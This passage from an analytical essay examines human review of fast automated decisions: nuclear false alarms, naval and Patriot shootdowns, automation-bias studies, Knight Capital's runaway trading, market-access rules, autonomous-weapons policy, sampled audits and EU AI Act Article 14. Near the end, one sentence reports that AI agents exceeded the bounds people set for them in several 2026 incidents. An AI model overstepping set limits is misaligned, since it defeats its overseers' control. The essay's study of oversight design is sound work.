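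| Patriot, 2003 | Software classified a British jet as a missile | About 1 minute | Electronic identification | 2 airmen died |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Recorded drill message | Up to 20 minutes | A phone call, after the public alert | Correction came after 38 minutes |

### American missile warnings, 1978 to 1980

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, uses satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines, then checks their warnings against radars that track the missiles themselves. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes this cross-check as a critical part of the design. The check takes time because the radars see a missile later than the satellites do. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a launch from the Soviet Union and the early radars about 15, according to the National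 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could leave as little as three minutes.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined an emergency call about a missile that seemed to be heading for the sea off Oregon. Only one of three West Coast radars had reported it, though with "high confidence", as Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. Four or five minutes remained. The duty officers decided not to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Faster communications would not have improved the decision, since Odom noted that he could have put the president on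 the line instantly, but with only uncertain data.

The order in which sensors respond can also be evidence. In June 1978 a similar call ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer error in one of its radar systems. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning because that radar came late in the warning sequence.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Data from a simulated attack got into the live display, and operators saw what Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes as the signature of an all-out strike on US command centres, bombers and missiles. Defence secretary Harold Brown reported the alarm to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled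 the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they had direct lines from some sensors. NORAD's screens showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but its radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers had ruled the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

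Ten fighters took off anyway, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces went on a higher alert. But Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

On 3 June 1980 SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong because, according to Hart and Goldwater, no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip was putting 2s in place of zeros in a message that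 NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. NORAD's staff had no display of what their computer was sending to the other command posts.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Afterwards the armed forces deliberately slowed SAC's response. Previously, the duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, which Budura (1980) records in *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for data directly from the sensors. The extra check took up some of the very few minutes that bombers on the ground have to escape a missile from a submarine.

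Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. Five years later GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be fair, because starting an engine is easy to undo and many steps short of an attack, but the Soviet Union could have mistaken American precautions for preparations to strike. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter after the November alarm. Political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive cites, argues that officers might have gone further if the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries.

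The most famous story from this period has an uncertain date. Brzezinski reportedly learned by telephone that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to June 1980. The number fits June better, because the faulty chip in June was producing 2s, while the screens in November showed 1,400 missiles.

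### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the Soviet bunker that checked satellite warnings when the computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the likely cause was sunlight that high clouds above a Montana missile base reflected into a satellite's sensors. The Soviet Union had just brought the satellites into service to extend its leaders' warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30.

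Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the new satellites, and that ground radars, which should have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing. The radar data were direct evidence of what was happening that night, but his main reason was an assumption about American plans, which would have misled him if the United States had opened with a small strike.

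In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by himself. Two parts of that story are in dispute:

- **What he did.** In some accounts he telephoned his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false, and in others he simply waited. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but also that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically.
- **What would have happened otherwise.** The story assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, Soviet plans in 1983 called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At least three higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm. If all of them had believed it, the likeliest result was a preliminary order that made the missiles ready to fire.

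Petrov deserves credit either way, since he couldn't know what his superiors would do. The Soviet Union apparently drew the same lesson about separate sensors as the American senators. The next year it began keeping a satellite in a different orbit, so that sunlight could not obscure both views of the American missile fields at once.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket climbing from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights but resembled a missile from a US submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Kimball recounts that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. The alert ended after several minutes, when the rocket's course showed that it was no threat. Outsiders can't establish how seriously Yeltsin considered a launch. Calling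 whoever had received the notice could have shown that the rocket was harmless sooner than watching it did.

### Firing too soon and too late

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been following the jet on radar, but Iraqi aircraft often flew nearby without attacking American ships. The crew radioed the pilot only when he was about to fire or already had. Nobody had switched the Phalanx gun to automatic mode, and the ship never fired a shot. The crew had had several minutes to warn the pilot, turn the ship or prepare the gun, so more time would probably not have helped unless they had also taken the jet seriously.

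The navy then emphasized more strongly a captain's duty to defend the ship before it was hit. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by military aircraft. The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

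His crew did try to check. They radioed warnings, most of them on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. Sailors also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification signal. The ship's recordings showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian signal. All 290 people on board died. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had concluded that the same aircraft was harmless.

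The computer on the Vincennes was right, and the crew misread it. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what they saw. Reading an altitude correctly takes seconds, and a calm second reader might have helped more than another minute, so the case is weaker evidence for longer decision times than it first appears.

The Patriot case of 23 March 2003 is better evidence for waiting. A US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen, after its software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew checked for an electronic identification signal but got no valid reply, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery also had no direct link to its headquarters. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have changed its classification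 if they had waited, because the jet was about to change its flight path. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

Human error can also cause a false alarm. On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced drill. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill", and one officer believed the attack was real. At 8:07 he sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state, clicking yes when the software prompted him to confirm. By 8:10 the US military had confirmed by telephone that there was no missile, but the correction didn't go out until 8:45. According to the US communications regulator's inquiry, the agency had no message prepared for a false alarm. A three-minute call before the alert would have used about a seventh of the 20 minutes that a missile from North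 Korea would take to arrive. The agency later required two people to send an alert, which adds only seconds.

### What one independent check is worth

Officers who hear an alarm need to know how often such alarms are real. Suppose a country suffers one missile attack a century and its satellites produce four serious false alarms a year. Over a century, one of its 401 alarms will be real. Suppose also that a radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms.

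| What the officers know | Real attacks per century | False alarms per century | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 1 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Radar shows nothing | 0.05 | 396 | 0.013% |
| Radar confirms | 0.95 | 4 | 19% |
| Two independent radars confirm | 0.90 | 0.04 | 96% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability with new evidence. If the radar confirms the alarm, the chance that it is real rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 5, so even an alarm from two good sensors is probably false. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,900.

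A radar report of no missiles is informative only if the radar has had time to detect them. If officers ask so early that the radar would have detected only half of all real attacks, a report of no missiles lowers the chance of a real attack to about 1 in 800. The same report a few minutes later is ten times as reassuring. When a missile fails to arrive on time, as happened off Oregon, officers know the alarm was false, but by then any chance to act has passed.

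The check also has to be independent. If whatever fooled the satellite also fools the radar half the time, the radar confirms 200 false alarms a century, and its confirmation raises the chance that an attack is real to only 0.47 per cent. In November 1979 several command posts saw the same attack on their screens, but the picture came from one computer, so their agreement was very little evidence of a real attack. In June 1980 the posts' screens disagreed, which helped to expose the fault.

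In a war or a crisis, alarms are more likely to be real. If one alarm in ten is real, a single radar confirmation raises the chance that an alarm is real to 91 per cent, and a lack of confirmation lowers it to about 1 in 180. The Stark's crew behaved as if an attack were almost impossible, and the Vincennes' crew as if it were almost certain. Both crews needed a better initial estimate of the chance of attack, as well as better checks.

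The Patriot crews in 2003 probably overestimated how often a missile warning was real. A Pentagon advisory board counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war. Software that classified 99.9 per cent of those flights correctly would still mistake about 41 of them for missiles. Even if it also detected all nine real missiles, more than four in five of its warnings would be false.

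A second sensor can confirm that a missile exists without showing that it is an attack. The American warning centre tracked up to 600 real launches a year in the late 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. A second sensor would have confirmed that the missile was real, but officers still needed time to follow its path until they could rule out a landing in North America.

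### Whether people use the extra time

Several experiments suggest that people often check a machine's advice badly or not at all, even when they have time. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, about 12 minutes each. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received correct advice. The doctors with correct advice scored 85 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.

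That result is evidence that training and 12 minutes are not enough, but it may overstate the harm from bad advice. The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial was also small, and doctors may check more carefully with a real patient.

To test the effect of time pressure, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved accuracy overall, but 7 per cent of the time a wrong suggestion overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong suggestions when it happened. In a second analysis of the same kind of task, the researchers found that people tended to accept advice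 that agreed with their own mistakes, and that time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency. These findings are tentative because there were so few participants, but they don't support a simple rule that giving people more time prevents automation bias.

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found a clearer benefit from time. They varied how many seconds people had to judge an AI prediction, and found that longer times helped people reject wrong ones. The researchers suggested giving people more time on the cases where the software is least certain, but a confident error like the 1979 false alarm from a simulated attack would get the least time under that rule.

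Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

Long practice with a reliable machine can make people less watchful. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the events they had to respond to. Students with an aid that usually alerted them noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, although their instruments showed everything they needed.

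Mitchell and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to deliberate thinking mid-task. If that is right, a reviewer who has no reason to doubt an alarm will mostly spend ten extra minutes agreeing with it.

Unlike many reviewers of AI decisions, the officers at SAC and the Pentagon had data that hadn't passed through the suspect computer. A loan officer who sees only the software's summary of an application may learn no more from it in an hour than in a minute, but she could use an extra ten minutes to phone the applicant's employer. An organisation that wants a review delay to be useful should therefore decide what separate evidence the reviewer will consult, and then allow enough time to get it.

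### What the records leave out

Every nuclear false alarm on record ended without a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a case that ended otherwise might have left nobody to study it. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 that led to emergency calls with senior officers. Hart and Goldwater list four, leaving out the alarm of 6 June. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), confirms that officers kept that alarm below the higher level. If people handled all five alarms correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

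Hart and Goldwater also come closest to counting the alarms that people handled without incident. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. If there were no failures in those 147 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2 per cent. But most of the cases were probably easy, so that rate is a poor guide to how people would handle a convincing alarm like November's.

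This count covers only one country for 18 months. NORAD had no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of a smaller alarm on 28 May 1980 until officials released a memo decades later. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). Russian records are much harder to obtain, which is one reason the Petrov story remains disputed.

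There isn't even a partial count for ships and air-defence batteries. Inquiries begin after someone has died, so nobody knows how many captains waited another minute and found that an approaching aircraft was harmless, or how many fired just in time. The Vincennes and the Stark therefore show that crews sometimes fire on harmless aircraft and sometimes fail to fire on hostile ones, but not which error is more common or how much an extra minute would change the rate of either.

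Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records how many the screeners catch. A similar test could show air-defence crews false tracks, randomly varying how much time they have and whether they can check a second sensor. The tests would have to stay off the live system, since a simulated attack caused the false alarm of November 1979.

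## Limits set in advance and audits afterwards

Officers can take months to decide what a crew may fire at, even when the crew has only one minute to judge a radar track and can't investigate it. Wherever a machine acts too fast for human review, people can still set ex ante limits, such as spending caps, permitted targets and stop conditions, without adding review delay. They can also carry out ex post audits, which add no review delay because people check actions after they have taken effect, and then reverse them, correct the system or punish someone.

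### How much a runaway system can lose

When nobody approves each action, a faulty system can go on losing money until something stops it:

**worst loss = loss rate × time to stop**

The loss rate is the most the system can lose in a minute. The time to stop includes noticing the fault, deciding what to do and shutting the system down.

Suppose the online shop's software automatically pays refunds of up to $100, and a fraudster finds a photograph that always gets a refund. At three payments a minute, the shop loses $300 a minute. If a supervisor notices after ten minutes, the shop loses $3,000, but if the fraud starts when the staff go home and runs for eight hours, it loses $144,000. A $5,000 daily cap on the software's refunds limits the loss to $5,000 a day, even if no one is watching. Once the software reaches the cap, further claims can go to a person instead of being refused, so a genuine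 rush of refunds only makes customers wait.

The best-known runaway system belonged to Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares in 2012. Before the market opened on 1 August, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. The old function kept buying and selling for 212 customer orders without registering that it had already filled them.

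In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost roughly $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for any reviewer to approve individually.

Staff spent much of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too. The table gives estimates of how much stopping sooner would have saved, assuming a steady rate of loss.

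| What stops the trading | Time to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find the fault, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| Staff shut everything down without finding the cause | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| An alert sounds after 5 seconds and staff take 2 minutes to shut everything down | 2 minutes 5 seconds | $21 million |
| Software blocks new orders once unwanted positions reach $2 million | Under a second | About $140,000 |

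The last row is based on the assumption that Knight would have lost the same share of its unwanted positions as it did, about 7 per cent of $6.65 billion. Knight had actually set the $2 million limit for the account where the positions piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders.

### What trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market-access rule. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. A broker must have controls that:

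- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, counting all the orders together
- reject orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates
- let only authorised people and accounts trade
- send reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff immediately.

The broker must generally keep these controls in its own hands and review them at least once a year. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, explains that the chief executive must certify the controls annually and that firms base the certification on periodic tests. The rule also covers harm that a broker might ignore if it counted only its own losses. FINRA's *Market Access* quotes a passage listing risks to other market participants and to the stability of the financial system.

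Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, partly because checks take time. Even a software check takes a few millionths of a second, which can matter when traders win races by 5 to 10 millionths. The rule removed most of the advantage of skipping the check because it applied to every broker. The same remedy would help the two firms that each gained by dropping human review, but it is easier to apply here because a software check is so quick.

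The SEC may soon make small changes to the text of the market-access rule. On 11 June 2026 it proposed rescinding two other trading rules, including the one meant to prevent trades at prices worse than the best price displayed elsewhere, with comments due by 17 August (Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026)). The proposal would also adjust provisions that refer to those rules, including the market-access rule (Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026)). These changes would probably leave the duty to set limits intact.

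European Union rules focus more on how quickly trading can be stopped. Since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm has had to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. It must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after the triggering event, and cap the price, size and number of its orders. Exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders too.

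A kill switch lets staff stop trading before they look for the cause of a problem, which Knight's staff did not do. But it cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so a firm that presses it after 45 minutes still owns what it has already bought.

### Pauses and price bands

On 6 May 2010 an asset manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It matched its pace to trading volume and had no limit on price or time. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster.

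The Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 in the afternoon, when the price had fallen 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. The exchange had programmed its software to do this whenever the next trades would move the price too far at once. The official investigation found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers became more willing to trade. The price then recovered, but a single crash can't show what it would have done without the pause.

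A person cannot work out what is happening in five seconds, so the pause helped because the exchange had decided beforehand when to stop trading. Shares had no similar pause set in advance, and many went on falling. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards.

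US exchanges have since adopted price bands. During most of the trading day, the shares of a large company can't trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the limit is 10 per cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except late in the day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading until the next day. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020.

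Unlike the five-second pause, these longer halts give people time to make decisions that would otherwise be latency-bound, such as whether to withdraw a faulty program. Like batch auctions, they change the timing for everyone, so a firm that uses the halt to think doesn't fall behind its rivals.

### Cyber plans and weapons

A company can approve its response to a cyber attack beforehand, in a plan that lists the machines that software may isolate on its own. The plan should name its owner and expire after, say, six months, because a machine that was unimportant in January may be running the payroll by June. No general US rule specifies which actions a company must approve beforehand. NIST's incident response guidance, revised in April 2025, is voluntary and covers containment by both software and staff.

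Armies set limits of this kind through their rules of engagement. US air-defence doctrine has three settings. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. The setting applies whether the crew approves each shot or only supervises the system.

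The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. The current text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or seek the operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

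Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new approval. These reviews cover a weapon's whole design, so they can take months without delaying any individual shot.

Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need those senior approvals if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets. Time-critical attacks correspond to losses from deadlines, and saturation attacks to losses from queues. The directive relaxes its procedure for some decisions that must be made quickly, but keeps its requirements for testing, limits and human judgement. It does not cover autonomous cyber operations.

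The policy may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually. No updated version appears to have been public by early October. Annual reviews could keep the limits in step with the technology, but could also lead to looser limits each time a rival speeds up.

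Congress may add its own limits. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved provisions in June that emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that links finding a target to attacking it. This would address a gap Talbert describes, in which software narrows a commander's choices before anyone asks her to approve a strike.

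### Checking afterwards

Card payments are a familiar example of auditing decisions afterwards. Software approves a payment, and the cardholder checks it later on a statement. If the payment was fraudulent, the cardholder's bank can recover the money from the shop's bank through a chargeback. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50 and generally allows 60 days from the statement to dispute an error. The credit limit caps the loss on each card in the meantime.

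This audit covers nearly every payment, because cardholders have a reason to check their own payments. It works less well when the victim can't see the mistake. Someone wrongly refused a loan by faulty software may assume the refusal was correct and never complain.

Share trading relies on surveillance instead. Brokers report their orders to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so that regulators can look for manipulation across exchanges. This requires complete reports. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, regulators have found firms that submitted incomplete data or missed the deadline for correcting errors, which is three trading days after the trade. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a similar record for AI agents, which would trace each action from its source data to its effects and add an entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

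An organisation that can't check every action can check a random sample. If *k* actions are bad and it checks a fraction *s* of all actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. The middle column below applies this to a 1 per cent sample and assumes that the auditor recognises every bad action. The last column assumes that the auditor recognises only 52 per cent of them.

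| Bad actions | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if the auditor recognises 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 41% |
| 300 | 95% | 79% |

The 52 per cent comes from *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta. Trained reviewers and specialists judged the same 397 business advertising accounts, which criminals might have taken over. The reviewers agreed with the specialists 84 per cent of the time, but only about 15 per cent of the accounts were compromised, so calling every account safe would have matched the specialists about as often. The reviewers found 52 per cent of the compromised accounts, and about half of the accounts they flagged were not compromised. These were deliberately hard cases, so auditors of routine refunds would probably do better.

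When an audit samples a fixed percentage of actions, its chance of finding a bad one depends far more on the number of bad actions than on their share of the total. A 1 per cent random sample is as likely to find at least one of 300 bad refunds among 30,000 as among 30 million. Random audits therefore catch frequent faults but often miss rare ones. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 10 bad actions, the organisation would have to check about 26 per cent of all actions.

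With a 1 per cent sample, the first bad action an auditor sees is, on average, the hundredth. At $100 a refund, the shop has lost about $10,000 by then, and may lose more before someone acts on the finding.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding errors by choosing what to check. They might look at every refund above $80 and 1 per cent of the rest. They could also use software to find suspicious cases. In Meta's test, an AI agent working alone flagged 92 per cent of the compromised accounts, although three out of four of its flags were wrong. Such an agent would be too inaccurate to decide cases itself, but it could help people choose which ones to check. Auditors would still need a random sample to find faults that the software can't recognise.

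Punishment can make auditing a small sample more effective against people. A fraudster who submits ten false claims for $100 each has about a 10 per cent chance of detection, so a penalty above roughly $10,000 would make the fraud unprofitable on average. A penalty doesn't prevent software faults directly, although it may persuade the company to test more carefully.

### Where limits and audits work

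Limits and audits can replace human review when people can reverse the harm or keep it small, write down in advance what the system may do, and correct a mistake before it spreads. Card payments meet all three conditions reasonably well, but missile defence does not.

| Fast decision | Limit in advance | Check afterwards | What a mistake can still cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Credit limit | Cardholder's dispute | Up to the card's limit, usually paid by a bank or shop |
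| Share order | Position and price limits | Surveillance | Losses up to the position limit |
| Isolating a laptop | Number of machines an hour | Staff reconnect it | Some lost work |
| Launching an interceptor | Area, time and type of target | Official inquiry | An aircraft and everyone on board |

In the last row, an audit can't undo a mistake, though it can help prevent the next one. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on the limits, such as allowing automatic fire only for an hour and only where there are no civilian flights. Some judgements are hard to turn into limits. Software can check whether an order exceeds $1 million, but there is no formula for deciding whether the civilian harm expected from an attack is excessive compared with its military value. That may be one reason the exemption in Directive 3000.09 covers only attacks on objects.

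People who write limits can also fail to foresee a case. On 24 August 2015, US price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. The bands were designed to calm trading in one share at a time, and they worked as designed. But a fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so the pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth and may have added to the confusion.

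A limit also fails if nobody connects it to the system or watches it, as happened with Knight's $2 million limit. Knight's computers also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but the company had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The problem continues in milder forms. FINRA's examiners have recently found firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo. A limit set far too high will pass a check for whether one exists but won't stop a runaway program in time. AI agents exceeded the bounds people had set for them in several incidents in 2026, so a limit that exists only as an instruction to the agent offers weak protection.

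Separate limits can add up to a large loss if many systems fail together. Suppose the shop runs 100 copies of its refund software, each with a cap of $5,000 a day and a 1 per cent chance of hitting that cap by mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, the average loss is $5,000 a day, and the loss exceeds $25,000 on about one day in 2,000. If all the copies share the same flaw, the average is still $5,000 a day, but the shop loses $500,000 on about one day in 100. A single daily cap of $20,000 on all the copies together would limit that loss to $20,000, which is why the market-access rule counts a customer's orders together.

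It is harder to say how often limits succeed. Regulators publish cases like Knight's, but nobody seems to publish a count of the faulty programs that limits stopped. There is even less evidence for weapons, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

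### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

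Most of this describes a person on the loop, so Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

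A stop button provides effective oversight only if someone can press it before serious harm occurs. If hiring software rejects 50 applicants an hour, an employer who stops it after a day can reconsider a few hundred applications. Knight was losing money so fast that even a two-minute reaction would have cost about $20 million.

Few of the fastest decisions fall under Article 14. The Act does not apply to military systems, its list of high-risk uses does not include share trading, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The clearest exception is AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. If such a system had a tenth of a second to disconnect a faulty power line, an operator with a stop button could not prevent a wrong disconnection, only keep the system from making another. Preventing the first would depend on testing and on limits, such as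 a maximum number of lines the system may disconnect at once.
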